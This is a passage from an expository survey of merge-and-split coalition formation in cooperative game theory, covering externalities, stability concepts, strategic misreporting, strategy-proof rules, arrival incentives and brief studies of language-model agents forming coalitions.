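If users start alone and conditions stay fixed, the Pareto test ensures that their payoffs never fall. Simulations can therefore show how large the gain is for a given value function and range of layouts.

The value function can also largely determine the size of the coalitions. In the ten-user example, coalitions of five give each member the highest payoff. The best size would fall to three if the penalty for false alarms were ten times as large, and rise to six if it were a tenth as large. The finding that users form many small coalitions therefore partly reflects the modelling choice of penalty formula.

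How well each user detects signals alone also affects convergence. *Coalition Formation Games for Collaborative Spectrum Sensing* repeats the simulation with users who observe the signal over a much longer time or a wider band, raising the time-bandwidth product from 5 to 1,000. Each user alone then misses only about 2% of signals, and merge-and-split stops immediately without forming any coalitions, although a planner could still reduce missed signals by grouping the users.

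With 50 users, merge-and-split gives slightly better detection at the lower setting than single users get at the higher one. Users can therefore save observation time or bandwidth by cooperating, but they gain little from cooperating at the higher setting.

Simulations are less informative about how long the process can take in other games. In the ten-user example, payoffs depend only on the size of a coalition, so each user can receive at most ten different payoffs and the process must stop within 90 steps. This limit does not apply when users are in different places, because they have many more possible payoffs. An average over thousands of random layouts shows how long the process usually takes in such networks, but a rare layout could take much longer.

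A run that converges doesn't prove that the process always will. Zhu and Han's simulation with ten players settled after a single split, but their process can cycle forever in a game with three players.

### Coalitions with language models

Two recent studies use language models in coalition formation, although neither uses merges and splits in the strict sense. In one, a model suggests what coalitions could agree on, and in the other, models choose their own coalitions.

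In *AI-Generated Compromises for Coalition Formation*, Briman, Shapiro and Talmon (2025) simulated groups that try to agree on a sentence about how to deal with global warming. Each agent has an ideal sentence and starts alone. In each round, the language model GPT-3.5 writes a compromise between the sentences of two coalitions, and the members who accept it form a new coalition. The process stops when one coalition contains a majority.

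This took an average of 4.8 to 7.5 rounds across four ways of prompting the model. When the model wrote random sentences instead, it took 41.8 rounds. The fastest method was to ask the model for ten possible compromises and pick the one closest in meaning to the average of the two coalitions' sentences, giving more weight to the larger coalition.

These averages can only describe small groups. Each round involves just two coalitions, so forming a coalition of half the agents takes at least four rounds with 10 agents and at least 499 with 1,000. An average of 4.8 is close to the minimum for 10 agents, which suggests that they accepted almost every compromise.

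One reason is that the agents are easy to satisfy, because they compare a proposal with the status quo and not with their coalition's current sentence. Suppose an agent's ideal is at distance 9 from the status quo and 2 from its coalition's sentence. The agent would accept a new sentence at distance 5, even though it is worse than the current one. Under the Pareto test, the agent could veto it. Briman and colleagues also tested a stricter rule under which members can leave only if enough of their coalition approves. When agents under this rule also accepted only proposals that they preferred to the status quo, some runs still had no majority after 10,000 rounds.

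In the second study, *Coalition Formation in LLM Agent Networks* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026), six agents formed teams to answer questions. The agents ran on GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 70B, models from 2024 that newer ones have since replaced. One agent at a time could move to another coalition, without anyone's consent. A run counted as stable if it reached a point within 30 rounds where no agent would move, and as unstable otherwise.

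| Prompt | Stable runs | Average number of rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Ask directly which coalition the agent prefers | 41.8% | 18.3 |
| Ask it to reason step by step | 58.4% | 14.2 |
| Ask it to compare skills, expected results and coordination costs | 73.2% | 11.4 |

The third prompt also made the agents more consistent, with the same answer given to a repeated question 86% of the time, compared with 64% under the direct prompt. In one unstable run, an agent with inconsistent preferences repeatedly joined and left the same coalition. A process that relies on a fixed ranking of coalitions can fail in this way even if the game has a stable partition.

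The percentages measure whether the agents wanted to move, not whether they would have gained by moving. Guo and colleagues define a coalition's value as the average of its best members' scores on three skills, minus a coordination cost of 0.15 × k^1.3 for k members. The members share this value equally. With the study's skill scores, every agent gets more than 0.5 alone and less than 0.2 in any larger coalition. Under this formula, the only stable partition has all six agents working alone.

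The larger coalitions did have an advantage in accuracy, which the formula leaves out. Teams that combined different models averaged 81% accuracy, compared with 68% to 76% for teams with only one model. A value function based on the accuracy of each team's answers might therefore have given the agents a reason to cooperate.

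## What changes when a merge or split affects outsiders?

In the games so far, a merge or split changed the payoffs only of the players who took part in it. Real mergers often affect others too. If two of the three firms in a market merge and raise their price, the third firm can sell more. With such externalities, the Pareto test no longer guarantees that players end up at least as well off as they started, or that the process ever stops.

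### How can a coalition's value depend on the whole partition?

When outsiders matter, a coalition has a separate value for each way the other players may group themselves. Let v(S; P) be the value of coalition S in partition P. Game theorists call v a *partition function*. *Equilibrium Binding Agreements* (Ray and Vohra, 1997) credits the idea to Thrall and Lucas. Ten players can form 1,023 coalitions, but there are 562,595 ways to pair a coalition with a partition that contains it, so the players may need to know about 550 times as many values.

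Abe classifies these games by how a merger affects other coalitions. A game has *positive externalities* if a merger of two coalitions always raises the value of every other coalition, and *negative externalities* if it always lowers it. Eyckmans and Finus (2009) list price cartels and public-good agreements as typical positive cases. Research partnerships can have negative externalities because they make their members stronger competitors. In some games, a merger's effect on other coalitions is positive in one partition and negative in another.

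A division rule again turns coalition values into payoffs, but each player now has a payoff for every partition. *Sequential Formation of Coalitions in Games with Externalities and Fixed Payoff Division* calls this list of payoffs a valuation and acknowledges that fixing the division in advance is a restrictive assumption.

### Can everyone involved gain while the total falls?

In *Optimal Coalition Structure Generation In Partition Function Games*, Michalak, Dowell and colleagues use a game with three players, each worth 4 alone. If two of them merge, the pair is worth 9 and the third player only 1. All three together are worth 11. The table shows two merges, with the surplus from each shared equally among the merging players.

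| Partition | Player 1 | Player 2 | Player 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| {1}, {2}, {3} | 4 | 4 | 4 | 12 |
| {1,2}, {3} | 4.5 | 4.5 | 1 | 10 |
| {1,2,3} | 4.83 | 4.83 | 1.33 | 11 |

Both merges pass the Pareto test, but the total payoff falls from 12 to 11 and player 3 ends with a third of their original payoff. Player 3 agrees to the second merge only because the first cut their payoff to 1.

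The game is superadditive, yet splitting the grand coalition would raise the total value, which could not happen without externalities. Under the total-value test, players 1 and 2 merge, raising their combined value from 8 to 9. Player 3 then joins them, raising the combined value of all three from 10 to 11. Finally, all three separate, which raises it to 12 and brings them back to the start.

Michalak and colleagues prove that the grand coalition has the highest total value if a superadditive game has positive externalities. Each merge then raises the combined value of the merging coalitions without lowering any other coalition's value. No split can therefore raise the total value of its participants, so the process again stops within n − 1 merges.

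### How can the Pareto test lead to an endless cycle?

Suppose players 1 and 2 prefer to be together when players 3 and 4 are apart, and apart when players 3 and 4 are together. Players 3 and 4 prefer to be together when players 1 and 2 are together, and apart when players 1 and 2 are apart. Each player gets 1 if their pair has the arrangement it prefers and 0 if not, except that anyone in a coalition with a member of the other pair gets 0.

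| Partition | Players 1 and 2, each | Players 3 and 4, each | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| {1}, {2}, {3}, {4} | 0 | 1 | Players 1 and 2 merge |
| {1,2}, {3}, {4} | 1 | 0 | Players 3 and 4 merge |
| {1,2}, {3,4} | 0 | 1 | Players 1 and 2 separate |
| {1}, {2}, {3,4} | 1 | 0 | Players 3 and 4 separate |

The last step restores the first partition. At each step, both participants rise from 0 to 1, so the step passes the Pareto test. No other step is possible in any of the four partitions. The pair that already has 1 would lose by merging or splitting, and in a coalition with members of both pairs, at least one member would lose their payoff of 1. If all four players start alone, the process therefore cycles forever.

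Apt and Witzel's proof that the process stops relies on monotonicity, which requires that an improvement for the participants also improve the partition as a whole. In this game, the two outsiders lose what the two participants gain, so the total stays at 2. The players also can't permanently rule out a step they have rejected, because a change elsewhere may make it attractive.

### Should outsiders have a veto too?

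One remedy is to require that a step harm no player, including outsiders. Every step is then a Pareto improvement across all players, so the process must stop. In the four-player game, this rule blocks every step of the cycle because each one lowers two outsiders' payoffs by 1, so all four partitions become end points.

Every partition in that game has the same total payoff, so the rule can't reduce it. In other games, the rule can prevent large gains. A merge that gave its participants 100 would fail if it reduced one outsider's payoff by 1. The participants could easily compensate the outsider, but that would require a payment across a coalition boundary.

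If the externalities are negative, outsiders lose from merges and gain from splits, so they would use the extra veto only to block merges. In the three-player game, player 3 would veto the first merge and everyone would keep a payoff of 4. If the externalities are positive, outsiders would block only splits.

A less demanding rule is to approve a step when it raises the total value of the whole partition, including outsiders. This also prevents cycles, but it allows individual players to lose. Gomes and Jehiel (2004) study a longer negotiation process and find that it must converge to an efficient state if any move away from that state needs the consent of everyone it would hurt.

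### Why might three players cooperate when no two will?

Heitzig gives an example of a public good, such as cleaner air, to which three players contribute. If player i contributes qᵢ and the total contribution is Q, the player's payoff is

Q − ½Q² − ½qᵢ².

Everyone benefits from the total, but each player bears the cost of their own contribution. A coalition chooses its members' contributions to maximise their joint payoff, taking the outsiders' contributions as given. With k members, each contributes k(1 − Q), because the coalition counts the benefit to all k.

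| Partition | Contributions | Payoffs | Total payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| All alone | ¼ each | 7/16 = 0.4375 each | 21/16 = 1.3125 |
| A pair and an outsider | ⅓ for each member, ⅙ for the outsider | 31/72 ≈ 0.4306 for each member, 17/36 ≈ 0.4722 for the outsider | 4/3 ≈ 1.3333 |
| All together | 3/10 each | 9/20 = 0.45 each | 27/20 = 1.35 |

If two players form a pair, they contribute more, and the outsider responds by cutting their contribution from ¼ to ⅙. The total payoff rises, but the outsider's payoff rises by more than the total, and the pair loses 1/72 between them, so no pair will form. If all three merge at once, nobody is left to free-ride, and each player's payoff rises from 0.4375 to 0.45. A process limited to pairwise merges would miss this step.

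If a pair already exists, the outsider will refuse to join for an equal share, since it would receive 0.45 instead of the 0.4722 it gets by staying out. Joining still creates a surplus of 1/60, so everyone could gain if the outsider received more than the others. Sharing the surplus equally would give the outsider about 0.4778 and the other two about 0.4361 each. But those two could do better by separating, which raises their payoffs to 0.4375 each, and then proposing a merge of all three at 0.45 each.

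The outsider would lose from that separation. If outsiders had a veto and coalitions always shared their value equally, the outsider would block the split and also refuse to join. The process would then stop at a total of 1.3333, and the free rider would keep its advantage. If only participants had a veto, the process would reach the grand coalition from any starting point.

### What becomes of a coalition that someone leaves?

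Leaving a coalition of all three players benefits the player who leaves only if the other two stay together. In that case, the player free-rides on their cooperation and gets 0.4722, up from 0.45. If the other two separate, the player gets only 0.4375.

Hart and Kurz defined two kinds of stability, based on what players who consider leaving expect to happen to their old coalitions. Under *γ-stability*, they expect the remaining members to split into single players. Under *δ-stability*, they expect the remaining members to stay together. Abe illustrates the difference with the partition {1,2,3}, {4,5,6}, {7,8}. If players 3 and 4 leave to form a pair, the result is {1}, {2}, {3,4}, {5}, {6}, {7,8} under the γ rule and {1,2}, {3,4}, {5,6}, {7,8} under the δ rule. Under either rule, a partition is stable if no group can rearrange itself so that all its members gain.

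The two rules correspond to different ways of making an agreement. Suppose each player names the coalition they want to join. Under the γ rule, a coalition forms only if every player in it names it. Under the δ rule, all players who name the same coalition form a group, even if some of its other members named a different one. If players 1 and 2 both name {1,2,3} and player 3 names {2,3}, everyone is alone under the γ rule, while players 1 and 2 form a pair under the δ rule.

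In the public-good game, this makes the difference between full cooperation and no stable partition at all:

| Partition | If the old coalition dissolves (γ) | If the others stay together (δ) |
|---|---|---|
| All alone | Unstable: all three gain by merging | Unstable: all three gain by merging |
| A pair and an outsider | Unstable: a member gains by leaving | Unstable: a member gains by leaving |
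| All together | Stable: a player who leaves falls to 0.4375 | Unstable: a player who leaves rises to 0.4722 |

With positive externalities, a player who leaves a coalition would rather face one large coalition than several small ones, so the threat that the coalition will dissolve discourages leaving. With negative externalities, dissolution makes leaving more attractive.

Hart and Kurz also defined two concepts under which groups deviate more cautiously. A partition fails *α-stability* only if some group can choose an arrangement that benefits all its members however the other players regroup. It fails *β-stability* if some group has, for each way the others might regroup, an arrangement that benefits all its members. Abe notes that every γ-stable or δ-stable partition is β-stable, and every β-stable partition is α-stable. Without externalities, all four concepts reduce to core stability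 because outsiders' reactions no longer affect the group.

In *The Projective Core of Symmetric Games with Externalities*, Abe and Funaki (2018) assume that outsiders keep their existing arrangement, and call the resulting version of the core the most myopic.

### Would the remaining members really stay together?

Ray and Vohra object that both rules fix how the remaining members react, whether or not that reaction is in their interest. In Heitzig's game, the two remaining players would each get 0.4306 together and 0.4375 apart, so they would separate, and a player who foresees this has no reason to leave.

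In Ray and Vohra's model, all the players start in one coalition, and any group may leave to form its own. Only players in the same coalition can make binding agreements with each other. Before leaving, a group considers which further departures would follow and compares the final result with what it has now. Groups that have separated can't merge again.

One application is a public good that gives each person a benefit of √y when total spending on it is y. A coalition of s people maximises s√y − y, so it spends s²/4. If one coalition is larger than all the others, only its members contribute, because smaller coalitions would want less of the good than it already provides. Each contributor gains s/2 − s/4 = s/4, and each free rider gains s/2.

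If all three people contributed together, each would gain 0.75. A person who left would gain 1 by free-riding on the other two. Those two would stay together, since each would gain 0.5 and neither could do better by leaving the other, so the agreement among all three collapses.

With four people, the agreement holds. Someone who left would hope to gain 1.5 by free-riding on the remaining three, but one of those three would leave too. The first person to leave would then gain only 1 from the two remaining contributors, which is no more than staying would bring.

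| People | Gain to each if all contribute | Contributors left after departures | Gain to a free rider | Do all contribute? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | Yes |
| 3 | 0.75 | 2 | 1 | No |
| 4 | 1 | 2 | 1 | Yes |
| 5 | 1.25 | 4 | 2 | No |
| 6 | 1.5 | 4 | 2 | No |
| 7 | 1.75 | 4 | 2 | No |
| 8 | 2 | 4 | 2 | Yes |

Ray and Vohra prove that in this example, everyone contributes only if the number of people is a power of two. For other numbers, some people have an incentive to leave the larger coalition because a smaller one is stable. This is true even though everyone knows everyone else's preferences and agreements are costless to make.

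### When do mergers between firms pay?

Their other application is a market in which identical firms choose how much of the same product to sell. With m coalitions, each coalition's profit is proportional to 1/(m + 1)², whatever its size. Three firms could earn 9 each on their own. If two merged, they would earn 8 each and their rival 16, because the merged firms would cut output and the rival would sell more. If all three merged, they would earn 12 each. As with the public good, the firms gain from merging only if all three merge.

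Small mergers are even less attractive in markets with more firms. Salant, Switzer and Reynolds showed that a merger of fewer than 80% of the firms lowers the average profit of those that merge, if the others stay separate. With ten firms, at least nine would have to merge at once to raise their average profit.

Ray and Vohra find that an agreement among all the firms survives with two, three, four or nine firms, but not with five to eight. Suppose there are five firms, and each earns 8 under the full agreement. If one firm leaves, the other four can form two pairs, which gives the lone firm 10 and the others 5 each. The pairs hold together because a firm that left its pair would earn 6.4 at first, but the other pair would then break up and every firm would end with about 4.4. The first firm therefore gains by leaving the full agreement.

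The full agreement is efficient only from the firms' point of view. It makes them a monopoly, so their customers, who are not players in this game, pay a higher price.

Inefficiency can also arise outside these markets. Ray and Vohra construct a three-player game in which each player gets 2.6 if all act alone. If two cooperate, they get 2.7 each and the third gets 3.7. No agreement can give all three 3.7, so someone always prefers to leave, and the other two prefer to stay together. The result still holds if all the payoffs change slightly, and the construction extends to any larger number of players.

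The inefficiency that Ray and Vohra find depends on the rule that separated groups can't merge again. In the three-person public-good example, the two contributors gain 0.5 each and the free rider gains 1, for a total of 2, while all three could gain 2.25 together. With transferable payoffs, a merge could therefore benefit everyone. Ray and Vohra acknowledge this, but point out that another player might then leave. Under the Pareto test for splits, the others could veto that departure, so the inefficiency also measures the value of an enforceable veto.

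### Do externalities make coalitions too small or too large?

In 1997, the economist Sang-Seung Yi related the coalitions that form in equilibrium to whether externalities are positive or negative. Eyckmans and Finus summarise this literature as finding that positive externalities encourage free-riding and lead to small stable coalitions, while negative externalities encourage players to join and lead to large ones. *Endogenous Formation of Research Coalitions with Spillovers* similarly finds that when firms benefit from each other's research, a coalition of all firms would be best for society but is rarely an equilibrium. The paper treats this as a reason to subsidise research consortia.

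The result also depends on who controls membership. Under *open membership*, anyone may join a coalition without its members' consent. Earlier work found that this rule leads identical firms to form the grand coalition. *Stable coalition structures with open membership and asymmetric firms* (Belleflamme, 1998) shows that this finding depends on the firms being identical.

A large coalition can leave everyone worse off. In the three-player game where each player gets 4 alone, if coalitions share their value equally, players 1 and 2 get 4.5 each once they form a pair, and player 3 gets 1. Under open membership, player 3 then joins and everyone gets 3.67, less than at the start. Nobody then wants to leave alone, because the other two would stay together and the player who left would get 1. Under the Pareto test, players 1 and 2 would refuse to admit player 3 because their payoffs would fall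 to 3.67, so player 3 would be left with 1.

*Membership Rules and Stability of Coalition Structures in Positive Externality Games* (Finus and Rundshagen, 2009) compares six sets of rules for forming treaties under positive externalities. Agreements are easier to sustain when members can exclude newcomers and when forming a coalition requires more consensus. The Pareto test for merges has both features, since a coalition can grow only if none of its members loses.

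## Can an agent gain by refusing a step or misreporting its value?

The merge-and-split process assumes that players accept every step that helps them and tell the truth about what coalitions are worth. In some games, a player does better by refusing such a step or misreporting a coalition's value.

### When does it pay to refuse an improvement?

In the earlier game, {1,2} is worth 1, {1,3} is worth 2 and every other coalition is worth 0. If everyone starts alone and player 2 proposes the first merge, equal sharing would raise player 1's payoff from 0 to 0.5, so the merge passes the Pareto test. But player 1 would then be stuck, because no permitted step leads from {1,2} to {1,3}. Player 1 gets 1 by refusing and waiting for player 3.

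If player 2's offer stays open, player 1 loses only time by refusing it. If the offer lapses and player 3 agrees to merge with probability p, player 1 gets p on average by refusing, and so gains only if p is greater than ½. Player 2 cannot outbid player 3, because even if player 2 gave up the pair's whole value of 1, player 1 would get no more than from an equal split with player 3.

This refusal raises the total from 1 to 2, but other refusals lower it. In Aumann and Dreze's game, where coalitions of one, two and three players are worth 0, 8 and 9, merging all three would give each player 3. If players 1 and 2 refuse and form a pair, they get 4 each, player 3 gets nothing, and the total is 8 instead of 9. However, a player who doesn't know which pair will form, and considers all three equally likely, should accept the 3, because refusing gives an expected payoff of two-thirds of 4, or about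 2.67.

Under the Pareto test, no player gains by refusing a step if payoffs depend only on a player's own coalition and a strictly D_c-stable partition exists. Every sequence of merges and splits then ends in a partition that gives each player their highest possible payoff, so accepting an early offer can't keep anyone from a better outcome.

### How can a false report change the result?

Suppose a coordinator collects reports and carries out the merge with the largest reported gain first. In the game where player 1 can pair with player 2 or player 3, truthful reports lead to {1,3}, and player 2 gets nothing. But if only player 2 knows what {1,2} is worth, player 2 can claim that it is worth 3. The coordinator then merges players 1 and 2, who have only 1 to share. Compared with truthful reporting, player 2 gains 0.5, player 1 loses 0.5, and player 3 loses 1. The pair stays together even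 after the others discover the lie, because splitting would reduce both members' payoffs to 0.

Players can also get a larger share by lying about what they are worth alone. Suppose again that player 1 is worth 4 alone, player 2 is worth 1 alone, and they are worth 6 together. If they share the surplus equally, they get 4.5 and 1.5. If player 2 claims to be worth 1.8 alone, the surplus appears to be only 0.2, and the payoffs become 4.1 and 1.9. But if player 1 also lies and claims 4.8, the claims add up to 6.6. The merge then appears to lose value, so it fails even though both players could have gained.

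When preferences are private, a player can lie to block one merge and bring about another. The payoffs below match the rankings in an example from *Strategy-Proof Coalition Formation* (Rodríguez Álvarez, 2006).

| Coalition | Player 1 | Player 2 | Player 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| {1,2} | 2 | 2 | – |
| {1,3} | −1 | – | 2 |
| {2,3} | – | 1 | −1 |
| {1,2,3} | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Alone | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Suppose player 1 chooses among the coalitions that every member claims to prefer to being alone. If everyone is truthful, player 1 chooses {1,2}, and player 2 gets 2. But if player 2 claims to prefer being alone to being in {1,2}, player 1 chooses {1,2,3}, and player 2 gets 3. In a merge-and-split process, player 2 could get the same result without lying, by refusing to merge with player 1 and waiting for all three to merge.

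### Can any rule make honesty the best choice?

A rule for choosing partitions is *strategy-proof* if no player can gain by misreporting their preferences, whatever the others report. Sonmez (1999), in *Strategy-Proofness and Essentially Single-Valued Cores*, considered games with at least three players who are never indifferent between two coalitions. No strategy-proof rule for these games always chooses a Pareto-optimal partition in which every player does at least as well as they would alone.

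The game in the table proves this for three players. Only two partitions, {{1,2}, {3}} and the grand coalition, meet both conditions, so the rule has to choose one of them.

- If the rule chooses {1,2}, {3}, player 2 can claim to prefer being alone to being in {1,2}, while still accepting {1,2,3}. Only the grand coalition then appears to meet both conditions, so the rule has to choose it, and player 2 rises from 2 to 3.
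- If the rule chooses the grand coalition, player 1 can claim to prefer being alone to any coalition with player 3. Only {1,2}, {3} then appears to meet both conditions, and player 1 rises from 1 to 2.

A merge-and-split process has the same problem if every player starts alone. Either players 1 and 2 or all three players can merge first, and in each case one player gains by rejecting the merge.

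Both partitions in this example are in the strict core, meaning that no coalition could make some of its members better off and none worse off. Sonmez proved that this causes the difficulty, because a strategy-proof rule can meet the two conditions only if all strict-core partitions of a game are equally good for every player. The rule must also choose one of these partitions whenever any exist. Takamiya (2003), in *On strategy-proofness and essentially single-valued cores*, proved a converse, that a rule that chooses from the core is strategy-proof if the strict core always contains essentially one outcome and the range of possible preferences is rich enough.

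### What do truthful rules give up?

One way to get truthful reports is to ban some coalitions in advance. Rodríguez Álvarez studied *single-lapping* rules, under which any two permitted coalitions share at most one player, and permitted coalitions that overlap in a cycle all share the same player. These conditions ensure that there is always a permitted coalition that all its members rank first. The rule forms that coalition, removes its members and repeats the process with the remaining players. Members of the first coalition already have their favourite, and nobody else can get them to join a different coalition by lying.

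Rodríguez Álvarez proved that no other rules are strategy-proof, leave nobody worse off than they would be alone, and choose a partition that is Pareto-optimal among the permitted ones. This holds even if preferences are additively separable, meaning that each player values a coalition by adding up the values they assign to their partners.

The bans can reduce the total value because the designer has to choose them before seeing any reports. In the earlier six-player circle, the six neighbouring pairs form a cycle, so a single-lapping rule has to ban at least one. If the only neighbouring pair it bans is {6,1}, which is worth 6, then {2,3} and {4,5} form, players 1 and 6 stay alone, and the total is 14 instead of 18. Banning {1,2} instead would keep the total at 18, but the designer can't know that in advance.

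Restricting the preferences players can have can also prevent profitable lies. Rodríguez Álvarez describes a result by Alcalde and Revilla for players who care most about having the partners they like and only then about avoiding those they dislike. For such players, there is a strategy-proof rule that always selects a core-stable partition. In the three-player game, all the true preferences are of this kind, but player 1's lie is not, because it puts avoiding player 3 ahead of being with player 2. The rule can therefore choose the grand coalition without giving player 1 a profitable lie.

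Flammini, Monaco and Zhang (2017), in *Strategyproof Mechanisms for Additively Separable Hedonic Games and Fractional Hedonic Games*, measured how much total payoff is lost when players must have no incentive to lie. They studied additively separable games and fractional hedonic games, which divide each player's sum by the size of the coalition. The table shows the share of the highest total that a strategy-proof rule without payments or randomness can guarantee for n players.

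| Values that players may assign to each other | Payoff is the sum | Payoff is the sum divided by coalition size |
|---|---|---|
| Anything from −1 to 1 | No positive share | No positive share |
| Anything from 0 to 1 | All of it | 2/n |
| −1, 0 or 1 | At most 1/(n − 2) | At most ½ |
| 0 or 1 | All of it | Between ½ and ⅚ |

When the payoff is a sum and no value is negative, the rule can put everyone in one coalition and ignore the reports. In the other type of game, the same rule guarantees 2/n of the highest total, which is only a tenth with 20 players. A rule that did better would have to respond to high reported values, so a player who would otherwise get nothing could exaggerate.

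The first row follows from a conflict between two players. Suppose player 3 values player 2 at 0.9, and player 2 slightly dislikes player 3, at −0.001. The only other benefit is the 0.001 that player 1 gets from being with player 2. Putting everyone together gives the highest total, 0.9. But if player 2 claimed to value player 3 at −1, the highest total would appear to be 0.001. To guarantee any positive share of that total, even a rule that chooses at random must put players 2 and 3 together less than 1% of the time. Strategy-proofness then requires the same limit when player 2's dislike is slight, so the expected total is at most about 0.01.

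This overstates the loss to a merge-and-split process. Player 2 would veto any merge with player 3 under the Pareto test, so the process cannot reach the highest total even if everyone is truthful.

Some researchers require only that a rule allow no obvious lies. A lie is *obvious* if its best possible result is better than the best from telling the truth, or its worst possible result is better than the worst from telling the truth. *Non-obvious Manipulability in Hedonic Games with Friends Appreciation Preferences* (2025) notes that ruling out only obvious lies avoids well-known impossibility results in voting. *Non-Obvious Manipulability in Additively Separable and Fractional Hedonic Games* (2025) shows that, in the two types of games above, no rule that maximizes the total payoff allows an obvious lie. The paper also gives fast rules without obvious lies that guarantee 1/n of the highest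 total when payoffs are sums, and half of it when payoffs are divided by coalition size.

This protection works best when players report once and know little about what the others will report. During merges and splits, players can see which coalitions have formed and which offers they have received, so they may spot profitable lies that are not obvious in this sense.

### Do merge-and-split mechanisms ensure truthful reports?

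Engineers have proposed merge-and-split for cloud providers and drones, whose costs may be hidden from others. *On Coordination of Smart Grid and Cooperative Cloud Providers* (2020) studies how providers merge and split at given electricity prices, and under what conditions they settle into stable coalitions. But stability concerns what providers do once coalition values are known, so it does not imply that they would report their costs truthfully.

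*Joint Auction-Coalition Formation Framework for Communication-Efficient Federated Learning* (2020) combines merge-and-split with an auction. To judge a merge or split, drones use the auction bids to calculate the highest profit they could make under the new partition.

Even if an auction encourages truthful bids in every fixed partition, players may still gain by lying in the whole procedure, because a bid can also influence which partition forms. Player 2 gains from its false claim about {1,2} only because the claim changes who merges. In a fixed partition, it would gain nothing by lying, since members share the value they actually produce. A proof of truthfulness therefore has to cover the merges and splits as well as the payments.

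### Can players gain by arriving late?

Recent work studies players who join a single coalition one at a time and choose when to arrive. Each arrival may raise the coalition's value, and the players who have arrived divide the increase immediately and can't take back earlier payments. A player may delay joining in the hope of a larger share, just as an agent may refuse a merge.

*Fair Incentives for Early Arrival in 0-1 Cooperative Games* (Ge, Zhang and Zhao, 2025) gives an example similar to the refusal game. A coalition is worth 1 if it contains player 1 and at least one other player, and 0 otherwise. Unlike in the refusal game, a third player does no harm. The table shows player 1's payoff under four division rules. A player is "essential" if the coalition's value would fall without them.

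| Who gets the increase | Order 1, 2, 3 | Order 2, 1, 3 | Order 2, 3, 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The newcomer | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| The essential player who arrived first | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| All essential players equally | ½ | ½ | 1 |
| Everyone present equally | ½ | ½ | ⅓ |

Under the first three rules, player 1 can gain by waiting. Once players 2 and 3 are both present, either can replace the other, so player 1 is the only essential player and takes everything. Under the fourth rule, player 1 doesn't gain by waiting, because it only adds another player to share with.

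Ge and others showed in 2024 that no rule for this game can both discourage late arrival and give each player their Shapley value on average over all orders. The Shapley value is ⅔ for player 1 and ⅙ for each of the others, so player 1's payoffs over the six orders must add up to 4. The rule must also be fair if only one partner ever arrives, in which case player 1's Shapley value is ½. Player 1's payoffs therefore add up to 2 over the four orders in which player 1 is not last, which leaves 1 for each of the two orders in which player 1 is last. But if arriving last pays 1, arriving earlier must also pay 1 to discourage late arrival, and the sum would then be 6 instead of 4.

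The two aims are compatible if no player who is worth 0 alone can become the only essential player. Suppose a project needs players 1 and 2 plus either player 3 or player 4, and the players arrive in the order 3, 1, 2, 4. If essential players share equally, player 2 gets ⅓ on arrival but could get ½ by waiting for player 4, because player 3 would then no longer be essential. Ge and colleagues remove this incentive by paying player 2 the share due at the earliest point when player 2's arrival would have completed the project. Player 2 then gets ⅓ either way, and player 1 gets ⅔ if player 2 waits.

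*Participation Incentives in Online Cooperative Games* (Aziz, Guo and Sun, 2026) drops the Shapley requirement. It requires instead that no player gain by arriving late, that newcomers who add value receive something immediately, and that essential players who are already present share in each increase. Dividing every increase equally among everyone present meets all three requirements as long as a newcomer never lowers the coalition's value. However, in the three-player game this rule gives player 1 an average of only 4/9 instead of ⅔, and it also rewards players who contribute nothing.

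Excluding players who contribute nothing preserves the three properties, but identifying them can require checking exponentially many coalitions. In a longer version with the same title, Aziz, Guo and Sun (2025) prove that no rule with equal shares can avoid this problem. They also give rules with unequal shares that exclude these players, and the number of checks these rules need grows only with the square of the number of players.

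If only a small group shares each increase in value, a player can again have an incentive to wait. In a four-player example from Aziz and colleagues, with numbers filled in, players 1, 2 and 3 are worth 6 together, and any coalition containing players 3 and 4 is worth 8. If player 3 arrives third, the first three players get 2 each. When player 4 arrives, players 3 and 4 split the increase of 2 because they can produce 8 alone, so player 3 ends up with 3. If player 3 instead arrives after player 4, the two split 8 equally and player 3 gets 4.

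None of these rules can guarantee every player at least their stand-alone value in every game. For example, if two players are worth 1 each alone but only 1 together, they cannot both receive 1 after merging. In a merge-and-split process, they would stay apart. In superadditive games, Aziz and colleagues solve the problem by first paying each newcomer their stand-alone value and then dividing the rest. All these results assume that the coalition values are known, so they protect against strategic delay but not against false reports.

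The problem is easier when players share costs. *Incentives for Early Arrival in Cost Sharing* (2024) gives a method that encourages early arrival and charges each player their Shapley value on average, provided that adding players never reduces the total cost.

In *Coalitions on the Fly in Cooperative Games* (Zhang, Saha and colleagues, 2025), each newcomer joins an existing coalition or starts a new one, choosing whichever pays most on arrival, and can't switch later. If every coalition is worth between 1 and 12 and adding members never lowers its value, the paper's payment rule guarantees at least a quarter of the highest possible total, and no rule that never takes back payments can guarantee more. The guarantee assumes that players take the best immediate offer, so it does not cover a player who turns down 0.5 today to get 1 later.

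## Do agents who look ahead end up cooperating fully?

The Pareto test compares payoffs only immediately before and after a merge or split. Players who look ahead also consider what will happen next, so they may refuse a gain that would leave them stuck, or accept a loss that leads to a higher payoff later.

Players who look ahead do not always end up cooperating fully, as the models below show. There is a simple argument that they should, which *Binding Agreements II*, a set of lecture notes by Ray (2006), attributes to the economist Ronald Coase. He held that negotiations over binding agreements always end efficiently. If payoffs are transferable, any agreement that falls short of the highest total leaves something to gain, so the players should keep negotiating until they have it.

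### How do players value a whole path?

The standard framework comes from Konishi and Ray (2003), in *Coalition formation as a dynamic process*. Time runs in periods, and a partition and its payoffs are binding for one period. At the start of the next period, players can write new agreements. A player's value for partition x is the payoff there plus the discounted value of whatever follows:

vᵢ(x) = uᵢ(x) + δᵢ × Σ p(x, y) vᵢ(y).

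Here uᵢ(x) is player i's one-period payoff in x, and p(x, y) is the probability that the players move from x to y. The *discount factor* δᵢ, between 0 and 1, is the weight player i gives to the next period relative to the current one. At δᵢ = 0.5, a payoff of 4 next period is worth 2 now.

All players hold the same beliefs p, and in equilibrium their choices must produce these probabilities. A coalition may move only if none of its members expects to lose and it has no other move that all its members prefer. If some coalition has a move that would benefit all its members, the players cannot stay in the current state. Konishi and Ray prove that every game with finitely many states has such an equilibrium.

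Players who are left behind have no veto in this framework, unlike in a split under the Pareto test. In one of Konishi and Ray's examples, this costs the players full cooperation:

| Partition | Player 1 | Player 2 | Player 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| {1,2,3} | 2 | 2 | 2 | 6 |
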